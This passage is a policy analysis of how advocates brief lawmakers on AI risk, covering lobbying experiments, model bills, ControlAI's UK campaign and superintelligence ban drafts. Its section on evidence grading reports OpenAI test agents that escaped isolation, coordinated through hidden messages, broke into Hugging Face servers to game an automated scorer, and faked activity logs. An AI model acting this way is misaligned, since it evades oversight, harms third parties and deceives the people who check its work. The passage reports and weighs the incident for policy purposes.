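Hjort and colleagues measured something closer to a change in policy. They randomly invited 881 Brazilian mayors at a national convention to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters make more people pay their taxes, while 937 other mayors received no invitation. About 38% of the invited mayors came. Between 15 and 24 months later, attending had raised the chance that a mayor's municipality sent reminders by 10.3 percentage points, from 31.7% in the control group.

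The standard error was 5.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from nothing to about 20 points. The estimate applies only to mayors who attended, and the average gain across everyone invited is roughly 4 points. A reminder letter is cheap and uncontroversial, and a mayor can adopt it without assembling a majority. The researchers acknowledge that a recommendation with no research behind it might have worked as well.

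Studies without random assignment also suggest small effects on votes. *Lobbying and Democracy* (2025) estimates that lobbying modestly affects roll-call votes in Congress, and finds that groups often lobby members whose districts already lean toward their position. Pressure from voters may have more effect than information from lobbyists, since *Call Your Legislator* reports a substantial effect on votes when constituents contacted Michigan legislators about a bill.

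### Why the results differ

**How much legislators already know.** Information should matter most where legislators have little of it. They had little on the veterans' bills, because none of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans and the legislature had abolished its joint committee on the subject. The median House member co-sponsored 12.5% of veterans' bills before the committee was abolished and 4.7% afterwards. The northern legislators, by contrast, heard from colleges regularly.

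In 2021, AI was much more like the veterans' bills than it is now. Schiff and Schiff sent their emails before ChatGPT was released, when an invitation to an AI webinar was still unusual. By late 2026, legislators in Sacramento, Albany and Springfield have heard from OpenAI, Anthropic and their opponents, so a general introduction to AI risk probably adds little to what they know. It may still add a lot in a state that has never debated a bill on frontier AI, or for a member who took office this winter.

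**Party conflict.** Zelizer's briefings worked mainly on members who already tended to support the sponsor's other bills. Members with an average record of supporting those bills co-sponsored about 11% of the bills they were briefed on and 5% of the others. The briefings made little difference to members who rarely backed the sponsor. This is roughly what the subsidy theory predicts, so good information can widen a political divide by making potential supporters readier to act. In a separate study by Zelizer, group discussion among legislators appeared to narrow the party divide over bills, which is a reason to brief Democrats and Republicans together.

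*How new issues become polarized* combines a survey of 129 state legislators with case studies of AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. It finds that compromise was common at first, when neither party owned the issue and legislators deferred to nonpartisan experts. They may defer less as national politicians take sides. CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025) finds that state lawmakers take cues on what to prioritise from both national politicians and local constituents, especially politically engaged partisans. An advocate who brings evidence to a Republican legislator in 2026 has to compete with the president, who has called fears about AI a hoax.

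**Who delivers the evidence.** Zelizer worked for a caucus inside the legislature, and the Brazilian mayors heard about tax letters at a convention run by their own national association, so both groups of officials had reason to trust the source. In interviews for *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators*, legislators said they wanted stronger ties with universities and less dependence on lobbyists. One said, "It would be great if academics contacted us more." This is weak evidence, because people often tell researchers that they would like more research, but it is consistent with the experiments.

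The setting may matter as well. Camp and colleagues cite an experiment by Grose and colleagues in which lobbying legislative staff raised their members' public support for a budget item by 12 points. It worked only when the lobbyist took the staffer to dinner, not when they met in the capitol, so the information alone was evidently not enough.

**When the evidence arrives.** Camp and colleagues' lobbyists approached legislators after sponsors had largely settled the text of the bills. Earlier, a lobbyist can suggest a clause or help a committee rewrite one, but none of the four experiments measured that. The Research-to-Policy Collaboration worked at this earlier stage, and John Curran objected to Illinois's SB 315 while its text could still be changed.

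A legislator who never meets an advocate may copy one who did. In *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow*, Zelizer (2019) argues from two field experiments that changing one legislator's mind can lead others to follow. He looked at whether legislators changed position after a close colleague was briefed. His dissertation reports that these cues from colleagues had a large influence, and that a cue and a briefing together had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects.

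Two earlier studies by other researchers found no important influence of this kind. One used the random allocation of offices in Congress, and the other looked at ideologically similar legislators. Legislators may listen to friends or to people who know a subject rather than to whoever has the office next door. If Zelizer is right, advocates have a further reason to seek out members whom colleagues consult about technology.

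### What to expect for a bill restricting AI

Of these experiments, only Schiff and Schiff's was about AI, and they measured clicks and webinar attendance. Any prediction of support for an AI bill therefore has to rely on evidence from other issues, and Zelizer's result on veterans' benefits gives a rough sense of scale. If each briefing raised a legislator's chance of co-sponsoring by 5.4 percentage points, a campaign would need about 19 briefings to gain one co-sponsor. The ends of his confidence interval put that number between 10 and 90. Briefing every member of a 100-member chamber would raise the number of co-sponsors from about 8 to 13 or 14.

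That is far from a majority, but co-sponsoring a bill is different from voting for it, and a few more co-sponsors can matter if they include a committee chair or a respected member of the other party. The estimate is probably optimistic for an outside advocate with a contested bill. Veterans are popular, and although business groups opposed one of Zelizer's bills, nobody spent heavily to defeat them. If large developers oppose a frontier AI bill, their lobbyists will visit the same offices, often with their own experts and fact sheets.

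Advocates should approach sympathetic legislators while a bill's text can still change, and answer the questions those offices ask. A university, a caucus or a committee's own staff may be a better host for a briefing than a campaign group. A story is a reasonable way to open an email if the email links to the evidence.

The experiments give much less reason to expect that a briefing will turn an opponent into a supporter. They also did not include the governors who forced the largest concessions in California and New York. The Brazilian mayors are the closest comparison because they could also act alone, but sending reminder letters does not risk a fight with a state's biggest companies.

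## What should a briefing for a policymaker contain?

A briefing should cover the decision the policymaker faces, the relevant evidence and one specific request. Legislators often pass the briefing to an aide who missed the meeting, so it has to make sense on its own. One document rarely suits everyone who handles a bill, so advocates usually prepare several.

| Document | What it is for |
|---|---|
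| One-page summary | Gives a busy member the problem, the proposal and the request |
| Leave-behind | Gives staff a longer paper to check and quote after the meeting |
| Question-and-answer sheet | Prepares the advocate, or the bill's sponsor, for objections |
| Section-by-section comparison | Shows what each clause would change in current law or in a rival bill |
| Local impact note | Names the companies, agencies and costs in the member's own state or district |
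| Model bill | Offers statutory text that a sponsor can adapt |
| Expert testimony | Puts evidence on the public record, where members can question it |

Torres's *Congressional Briefing Printouts*, available online, gives volunteers two example documents for meetings with congressional offices. The advocate leaves the four-page *AI Safety Briefing* with the office. It includes examples of AI misbehaviour, with sources and dates under them. The one-page *Meeting Cheat Sheet* is for the advocate only and lists suggested replies to eleven common objections.

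A comparison of bill text is tedious to write but often the most useful document for staff. Between June and July 2026, for example, the sponsors of the main federal AI bill narrowed its limits on state law but removed their expiry date. An aide who read only that the limits had been narrowed would not know that they no longer expire.

The request in a briefing should be something the policymaker has the power to do. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez recalls a British parliamentarian who interrupted her explanation to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?"

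### Model bills

Many state legislators work part-time with little or no staff. New Hampshire pays its legislators $200 for a two-year term. A legislator in that position is unlikely to draft a statute on frontier AI from scratch, so an advocate who brings finished bill text removes a large obstacle.

Alexander Hertel-Fernandez tested this idea in *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (2014). He studied bills from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which brings businesses together with mostly conservative state legislators. Legislators were more likely to use ALEC's text when they lacked the time and resources to write their own, especially if they already sympathised with business. In 2019, USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity reported that, over eight years, legislators had introduced at least 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from model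 legislation, and more than 2,100 of them had become law.

These figures show how common copying is, but they don't show that the model text caused the laws. Some sponsors would have written a similar bill anyway. Charities also have no special advantage here, since an understaffed legislator can copy a company's bill as easily as a charity's.

For a frontier AI bill, the best starting text is usually a law already in force elsewhere. New York and Illinois borrowed from California's SB 53 but also copied its gaps, such as a definition of reportable incidents that can leave out a break-in by an AI agent. Anyone offering a model bill should say who wrote it, mark every departure from the original, and check that its definitions and the agencies it names fit the state's code.

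### Grading the evidence on the agent break-ins

Most claims in an AI briefing are measured results, official findings, company admissions, expert judgements or forecasts. Advocates should label each claim by type, because a legislator who repeats a forecast as a fact will be embarrassed when an opponent points out the mistake. The break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, shows why the labels matter.

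In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. They found a way to leave each other messages in a store of software packages, then used flaws in that store to reach the internet. On 10 July, one agent found Hugging Face login credentials that users had exposed online. By the next day, agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. On 20 July, OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents.

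For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' messages and reasoning. Two of the three work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents already knew how to produce the test's answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it into accepting those answers.

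| Grade | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Measured result | Wijk and colleagues' count of about 700 agents in the attack | AI agents did much of the analysis |
| Official finding | The California Assembly's analysis that SB 53 set no particular safety standards | It describes the July 2025 version of the bill |
| Company admission | OpenAI's statement that early signals should have triggered a faster response | The company chooses what to admit |
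| Expert judgement | The Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk, with hundreds of signatories | Signatures show concern but not how likely the harm is |
| Forecast | OpenAI's prediction that many other models will "soon" have comparable abilities | It gives no date |

The table is not ordered by reliability. A company's damaging admission about itself may be more reliable than a measurement from a small test. For example, OpenAI had little reason to invent its admission that an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs.

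Claims that favour the company deserve more suspicion. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI improved that system with hindsight from this incident, so the claim is weak evidence of how well it would detect a new one.

**What remains unknown.** Wijk and colleagues did not assess how badly the agents had compromised Hugging Face, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or how the behaviour arose in training. They took no payment, but OpenAI set the dates they examined, agreed the questions with them and could redact non-public information. They said their report noted any important redactions. They spent six days on site and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read the records, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

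The incident also gives little indication of how often OpenAI's public products would do this. The tests ran without the company's usual safeguards, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report omitted the exact prompt its researchers gave the agents. The break-in is good evidence that a developer can lose control of capable agents during testing, but not that the agents wanted to harm people or could cause mass deaths.

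A briefing should list other break-ins separately, because presenting them all as one attack would exaggerate it. During the same episode, an agent took control of an application that another company was running on Modal, a cloud platform. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI later said incidents involving the UK's AI Security Institute and Irregular were separate.

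*Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley called OpenAI's conduct "reckless" in a letter with 16 questions for the company. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI over its agents' attacks. A briefing can cite both as signs of official concern, but they are accusations, not official findings that OpenAI broke the law.

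### How much evidence should come before regulation?

Even well-graded evidence may not satisfy a legislator who thinks it is too early to regulate, as opponents of SB 1047 argued in 2024. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress told Governor Newsom there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, observed that many people calling for "evidence-based policy" at the time doubted that AI would ever pose catastrophic risks.

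Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors made a more careful case that year in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, where they called for a high standard of evidence for "highly committal" policies. In the version on Stanford RegLab's website, they warn that major legislation may do more harm than good if its drafters do not clearly understand the risks. This is a reasonable worry about a ban, which could stop useful research for years because of a mistaken estimate.

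*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that whether missing evidence justifies delay depends on the kind of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, while process rules govern how they do it, for example by requiring them to assess risks or report incidents. Missing evidence may justify delaying a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule sooner, because the process rule produces that evidence.

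Advocates doubt that companies will voluntarily disclose the dangers of their AI systems. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users, and Microsoft never published a report explaining why. Lawyers also advise companies against describing dangers in writing, since the documents could help an opponent in court. Unless the law requires companies to keep records, some of the evidence legislators are waiting for may never exist.

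Casper and colleagues also point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research to delay regulation, and that the 2024 proposal did not disclose that five of its authors had industry ties. These are good reasons to ask who benefits from delay, but they don't show that the proposal was wrong. Casper and colleagues call the cost of some unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible" without measuring it, and a yearly outside audit costs far more than registering a model.

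The two camps have since moved closer together. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025) argues that policy should help generate evidence as well as use it. Its co-authors include all three leaders of the expert group that Newsom appointed after his veto. The main remaining disagreement is over limits on what companies may build or release. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 contains no such limit, which is one reason weaker evidence could justify it.

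The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says that governments face an "evidence dilemma". Those that act early may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary, while those that wait may be unprepared. The report describes two ways to ease the dilemma: preparing measures that take effect when specific warning signs appear, and requiring developers to show evidence of safety before release. It does not recommend particular policies.

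The Hugging Face attack strengthens the case for process rules more than the case for a ban. OpenAI chose to publish its account and let in outside investigators, but another company might not. According to The Decoder, METR wants full investigations to establish whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's fixes would work. A legal duty to report or investigate could produce those answers. Advocates of a ban on superintelligence have to argue separately that waiting for better evidence is more dangerous than acting now.

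### One finding, three readers

Suppose that in December 2026 an advocate wants to brief a California Senate committee chair, the counsel to New York's governor, and Zoe Lofgren, who is in line to chair the House Science Committee. All three papers could open with the same paragraph:

> In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI says that nobody directed the attack, and that it linked the break-in to its agents on 20 July, nine days after they began running commands on those servers. OpenAI ran the tests without the safeguards it uses on its public products. Outside investigators, who did not assess the damage, found that about 700 agents took part.

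The rest of each paper would differ.

| | California committee chair | New York governor's counsel | Zoe Lofgren |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Did our law require a report? | Can the state act without a new bill? | What should a federal bill require? |
| Local facts | SB 53 does not list a break-in as a reportable incident | The RAISE Act starts on 1 January 2027, and a state office can add reporting duties by rule | The July FRONTIER Act covers loss of control without injury, but would stop California from adding its own duty |
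| Request | Add break-ins by AI models to the definition | Ask the office to propose a rule covering them | Keep the federal reporting duty in next year's bill |

The committee chair's staff will probably ask whether another part of SB 53 already covers the attack. The closest is the clause on models that deceive their developer. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents had faked parts of their activity logs, but the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer, not people. The briefing should say that lawyers could argue either way about whether the clause applies.

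This incident does little to support asking the chair for the shorter reporting deadline that Newsom has proposed. OpenAI went public on 21 July, a day after it made the connection. The long delay was in noticing the attack, and the deadline only starts once a developer discovers an incident.

The governor's counsel will want to know whether the office's power to make rules covers incidents outside the Act's definition. An advocate who isn't sure should raise the question and leave the answer to counsel. The briefing should also mention the risk of federal preemption.

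A briefing for Representative Lofgren can tell her that developers have lost control of agents in practice, which is enough to support a reporting duty. It would be wrong to tell her that the evidence she found missing in 2024 now exists, because the objection in her letter that year concerned mass casualties, and investigators reported none from the Hugging Face attack.

### How errors get into a briefing

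Advocates often copy from one another's summaries, and small changes build up. The *Meeting Cheat Sheet* describes one of its sources as "Lessons from 140+ congressional briefings on AI safety," and Torres repeats "congressional" on the web page that offers the cheat sheet. That source, by García Martínez, is about 140 introductory briefings in the United Kingdom, 126 of them with parliamentarians in person and 14 with staff alone. The parliamentarians sat in the Commons, the Lords and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

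Her advice comes from meetings in Britain, which has a different political system, though it may still be useful in Washington. Her employer, the campaign group ControlAI, separately reports briefing more than 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025, but her advice is not drawn from those briefings.

Other errors come from oversimplifying the evidence. The cheat sheet tells volunteers that experts put the risk from AI at 10% to 50%, and that "Even the floor is 10%," but expert opinion has no such floor. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton researchers whom Casper and colleagues quote, reject any attempt to estimate that probability. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a briefing booklet for policymakers, describes one camp that considers AI overhyped and another that considers it a powerful but normal technology. The cheat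 sheet also claims, without giving a source, that AI's creators understand about 3% of how it works.

Some claims were reasonable when first made but later proved wrong. On 29 July, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had been looking for test answers in Hugging Face's data. A month later, the independent investigation found that the agents were mainly looking for information about the scorer. An advocate who relied on the July article would repeat an explanation that both OpenAI's critics and its supporters could correct.

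### Checking a briefing before it goes out

Someone other than the author should check the briefing, because authors tend to read what they meant to write. Checking a short briefing takes an hour or two.

1. **Open the original source for every claim.** Find the sentence or number that supports it. If the only source is another campaign's handout, trace the claim further back or cut it.
2. **Check who, where and when.** Confirm the country, the people studied, the dates and what each number counts. This step would have caught the "congressional" error.
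3. **Label the evidence.** Mark each claim as a measurement, official finding, company admission, expert judgement or forecast, and note who paid for the work or set its limits.
4. **Look for later versions.** Search for corrections and follow-up reports. OpenAI (2026) first described the Hugging Face incident on 21 July, then added updates on 29 July and 26 August that pointed to new work.
5. **Check the bill again on the day before the meeting.** Read the latest text, compare it with the version in the briefing and confirm which committee has it.
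6. **Ask what would change the conclusion.** The Federation of American Scientists suggests that policymakers put this question to anyone proposing a policy, so the advocate should have an answer ready.
7. **Date the document and keep a list of who received it.** If an error turns up later, send those people a dated correction that says what changed.

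## What has briefing lawmakers one by one achieved?

ControlAI is a campaign group that wants governments to ban superintelligence. Since late 2024 it has briefed lawmakers one at a time, mostly in the UK. Its published figures make this the best-documented campaign of its kind. By May 2026, 125 UK lawmakers had signed its statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. One of its supporters has since brought a bill to the House of Commons, but the campaign had not changed UK law by early December 2026.

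ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* describes the strategy in two steps. Campaigners first design policies that target superintelligence and the technologies leading to it. They then inform everyone relevant in the democratic process, including lawmakers, civil servants and journalists, and ask each person to take a public position. ControlAI follows a fixed sequence with lawmakers: a cold approach, a briefing, a signature, a public statement and action in Parliament.

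### Inside a meeting

García Martínez (2025), who leads this work in the UK, recalls in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that she first looked for parliamentarians with an interest in AI. That was slow, and writing to everyone worked better than she expected. She followed up repeatedly, and reports that nobody was angry and some people thanked her.

A briefing takes about 45 minutes and is usually attended by two ControlAI staff, who assume very little knowledge of AI. By May 2025, García Martínez estimated that 80–85% of the parliamentarians she had met knew AI mainly from using chatbots for simple tasks. MPs typically had three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems.

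García Martínez opens her briefings by handing over the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk and letting the lawmaker read the names of the signatories, who include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. If a stranger simply claimed that AI could cause human extinction, the lawmaker would ask how, and the stranger would have to prove it. Some lawmakers suspect that chief executives exaggerate the danger to attract investment. She answers that the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed, and that some employees risked losing millions of dollars in shares to speak out.

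Next she uses the phrase "grown, not built" to explain how developers train AI. Engineers write ordinary software line by line, but an AI model learns patterns from huge amounts of data, and its developers cannot tell how it works by inspecting it. This helps a lawmaker understand how a model might deceive its developer although nobody programmed it to. She also compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must show that these products are safe before anyone uses them. One parliamentarian objected that a company's board would stop a dangerous project. García Martínez suggests responding by asking whether boards always prevent harm.

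The meeting leads to one clear request, that the lawmaker sign the campaign statement. The statement repeats the experts' warning, says that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and calls on the UK to deliver "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". Early on, MPs and staff who saw it predicted that nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction". At the end of the meeting, García Martínez asks whether a colleague might also be interested, and asks for an introduction if she can't reach that person herself.

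The method is easy to copy and suits listeners with little time. It also relies heavily on a list of names. Some experts reject these estimates of extinction risk, and a lawmaker who hears only from ControlAI may not learn that. A signature therefore shows that the lawmaker found the warning credible, but not that they weighed it against the opposing arguments.

### How many lawmakers signed?

By May 2025, about one in three of the lawmakers briefed had signed. The rate later rose to about 48.5%, according to an assessment of the campaign by lgonza and a co-author on the Effective Altruism Forum. Of the 125 signatories on 5 May 2026, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Roughly three full-time staff did the parliamentary work.

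The pitch may have improved, but other things changed too. García Martínez recalls that the first supporters were the hardest to win, because signing felt risky when nobody else had. After 40 to 50 signatures, supporters began introducing her to their colleagues, and emails from constituents made the subject more familiar. A lawmaker introduced by a colleague is probably easier to persuade than one who answers a cold email. García Martínez also credits the spread of deepfakes and the speed of AI progress.

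The 48.5% figure covers only lawmakers who did not already support the campaign when they met ControlAI. It excludes those who signed by email or before their meeting, and there may be many of them. ControlAI held a little over 160 meetings, and 48.5% of 160 is about 78, well short of 125.

Lawmakers who spend 45 minutes with a campaigner on AI risk are also likely to be more sympathetic than those who ignore the invitation, so the same briefing would probably persuade fewer than half of the remaining members to sign.

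Unlike the experiments on co-sponsoring, ControlAI's campaign had no control group. The signatures can still be credited to the campaign with some confidence, because few lawmakers would have signed such a statement unprompted. lgonza and the co-author report that when the campaign began, the California congressman Ted Lieu was the only sitting legislator in the world who had signed a statement on AI extinction risk. It is harder to tell how much the campaign contributed to everything that came later, since the attacks by AI agents in 2026 would have pushed Parliament to discuss AI anyway.

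ControlAI has begun similar work abroad. In Canada, one employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, and ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* says the group's work led to a series of hearings on superintelligence in the Canadian Parliament. In the United States, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff briefed 18 members of Congress, and aides in more than 90 offices, over a similar period. Members of Congress seem much harder to meet in person than British parliamentarians, who attended most of García Martínez's briefings. ControlAI has also held meetings in Germany, but its work there is at an early stage.

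### Was that unusually fast?

lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other UK campaigns and placed its recruitment speed at or near the top. They have a conflict of interest, which they disclose. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff founded. ControlAI also supplied data and had the chance to comment on a draft.

Their totals include different kinds of lawmaker, so the table divides each total by the campaign's length, first for all supporters and then for MPs alone.

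| Campaign | Supporters | Length | All supporters per month | MPs per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 MPs, peers and devolved members | 16 months | 7.8 | About 2.9 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 192 MPs and 54 peers | About 66 months | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| People's Pledge, for an EU referendum | 87 MPs | About 12 months | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 MPs | 42 months | 9.8 | 9.8 |

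Counting all supporters, ControlAI recruited twice as fast as Zero Hour, but it recruited MPs no faster. The People's Pledge signed up MPs at more than twice ControlAI's rate. MPs matter most for passing a law, because the Lords can only delay most bills and the devolved legislatures don't vote on Westminster bills.

García Martínez dates the first briefings to September 2024, three months before the assessment's count begins. Counting from then would lower ControlAI's overall rate from 7.8 to about 6.3 a month. Zero Hour's figure is an average over more than five years. Its recruitment may have slowed after the keenest members signed, which would lower that average and make ControlAI look better by comparison.

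ControlAI had a harder start than the other campaigns. It had no contacts in Parliament, and few members knew its subject. By contrast, 61% of the public already wanted an EU referendum when the People's Pledge began, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days. The Big Ask collected signatures on an early day motion, a kind of parliamentary petition, and signing one is a small commitment for an MP. Signing ControlAI's statement is a bigger commitment, although the statement names no bill and does not call for a ban. It also calls on the government to keep an existing promise, so a Labour MP could sign without opposing the party's stated policy.

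On the evidence, ControlAI was quick for a small team with an unfamiliar cause, but not clearly the fastest. The assessment also says ControlAI had fewer resources than any comparable campaign, but its own figures show Zero Hour had one or two parliamentary staff, compared with ControlAI's three.

The assessment concludes that ControlAI's work is among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction. Signatures per month can't support that conclusion because they don't measure how much the campaign has reduced the risk. Elections can also reduce a campaign's support. The Conservative Environment Network, another of the eight campaigns, went from having more than 130 MPs to 49 after the 2024 election. Peers don't face elections, so their half of ControlAI's Westminster support should last longer.

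The Big Ask is a better benchmark for political results. The government announced a Climate Change Bill 18 months after the campaign launched, and the bill became law two years later. Friends of the Earth had at least 120 staff, more than 100 allied organisations and about 200,000 people writing to their MPs. ControlAI had far fewer of each, and after a similar length of time its supporters had a bill that the government opposed.

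### From signatures to a bill

The Lords debated the subject first, on 8 January 2026, when one peer urged the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in the UK and seek an international ban, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026). Peers raised it again on 3 February, and Lord Leong replied for the government that it would "legislate where necessary" but without stifling innovation, as Parallel Parliament's *AI Superintelligence Debate* (2026) records. The second debate made a minister state the government's position in public but committed the government to nothing new.

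On 18 March, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who had signed ControlAI's statement, tabled an amendment (NC12) to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. ControlAI helped draft the amendment, which would have let ministers take powers to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, during an emergency. An emergency would have qualified only if it made large-scale disruption of critical infrastructure, serious damage to national security or severe large-scale harm to human life reasonably likely.

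Eleven Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru MPs backed an amendment that would have required data centre operators to install shutdown equipment and hold regular exercises, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. Operators could have challenged an order in the High Court. The government did not endorse the amendment. It later rejected the idea of an AI kill switch, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

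Sobel went further on 8 September, when he introduced a bill, written by ControlAI, to prohibit superintelligence. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech for a new law. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill and to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an international agreement. The signatories included 15 former ministers, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

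The letter is better evidence of commitment than the original statement because it named a bill and asked for a ban. The bill fits the subsidy theory of lobbying, since Sobel already agreed with ControlAI and the group gave him a finished text.

**The government's answer** Ministers accepted that there was a problem. The day before Sobel introduced his bill, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told MPs that the ability to control AI models must advance with their capabilities (Narayan, *Artificial intelligence update*, 2026). But the government said the bill was not the right approach. It was instead exploring narrower action on national security risks (Figueiredo, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). On 28 September it restated its policy that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems where people use them (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

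Without the government's support, Sobel's bill had little chance of becoming law. The Commons had listed its second reading for Friday 13 November, but MPs probably did not debate it that day, because Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, calls a debate on 19 November the first on the subject in the Commons chamber.

Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, led the November debate. He planned to call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems, limits on what he called runaway machine intelligence, and British leadership on an international agreement. Backbench debates like his can add to pressure on ministers but cannot change the law.

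The prime minister's tone has changed. On 30 November Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs, that AI was at a "tipping point". He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said that Britain would seek a "Manchester Compact" during its G20 presidency. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims for that agreement: people should be able to tell when AI goes wrong and step in; developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should check the developers; and AI should be kept out of the hands of bad actors. Most of these aims are closer to the American state laws than to Sobel's bill, and none of them is a ban on superintelligence.

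ControlAI's supporters had asked for AI to be part of the G20 presidency, so they may have had some influence, but other causes look stronger. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that Burnham read MPs parts of a letter he had received that weekend from the government's AI Security Institute, which said that AI capabilities could outpace human control. He also disclosed that attackers had used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions. Tom Ough of UnHerd, a commentator quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, credits that attack and the letter. ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office by February 2026, but Burnham did not take office until July.

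### A similar proposal in Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, have proposed a US ban on artificial superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would also pause all advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would look for dangerous capabilities, supervise their removal and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the ban could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty" (forced dissolution).

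This proposal goes far beyond the FRONTIER Act's power to suspend a particular model in an emergency. It has little chance of becoming law while Donald Trump is president. He wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

### Would a ban work?

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so lawmakers have to define it in advance. The American proposal covers any AI system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. It separately covers systems capable of disempowering humanity. A prosecutor might argue that some existing models already meet the first test, depending on how broad a range the definition requires.

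ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a published draft for the UK, defines superintelligence by its effect rather than by a measure of intelligence. The term covers an AI system that could seriously damage national security because it can defeat or evade the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. A developer might not know that a model could do this until it was too late. A specialised hacking tool might also meet the definition without being especially intelligent.

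The draft addresses the problem of late discovery by also restricting "precursors", the skills and research that might lead to superintelligence. The skills include hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technologies without meaningful human control. It also prohibits highly automated AI research, in which AI models help choose the goals or methods without a person's approval at each stage.

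These restrictions would apply well before anyone came close to superintelligence. For example, a British security company might train a model to break into computer networks by itself so that customers can test their defences. On a plain reading of the draft, work designed to improve that skill counts as helping to develop superintelligence. Its good intentions would be no defence. The company's staff could face up to life in prison, and the company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

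Supporters can reply that banning only the finished system would come too late, and that autonomous hacking is the kind of ability that worries them. Under the draft, courts would also consider each person's role and precautions when sentencing. But it has no clear exemption for defensive research, and a government that adopted it would probably need one. The draft also has simpler faults. For example, the clause that sets the penalty for ignoring required precautions refers to the wrong subsection.

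The draft's enforcement relies partly on tracking computing power, because training a very capable model takes large numbers of specialised chips. Major suppliers of computing power would have to record who uses it and why. Inspectors could enter business premises and test AI systems, and the home secretary could order a company to stop dangerous work for up to six months at a time. Tracking could work while training needs large data centres, but it would become harder if developers learned to build equally capable models with far fewer chips.

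The ban would apply only to activities in the UK, so a company that trained a prohibited model in Texas would commit no offence unless a substantial part of the work took place in Britain. The most obvious effect might be to send research abroad, along with jobs and the experts Britain's AI Security Institute needs.

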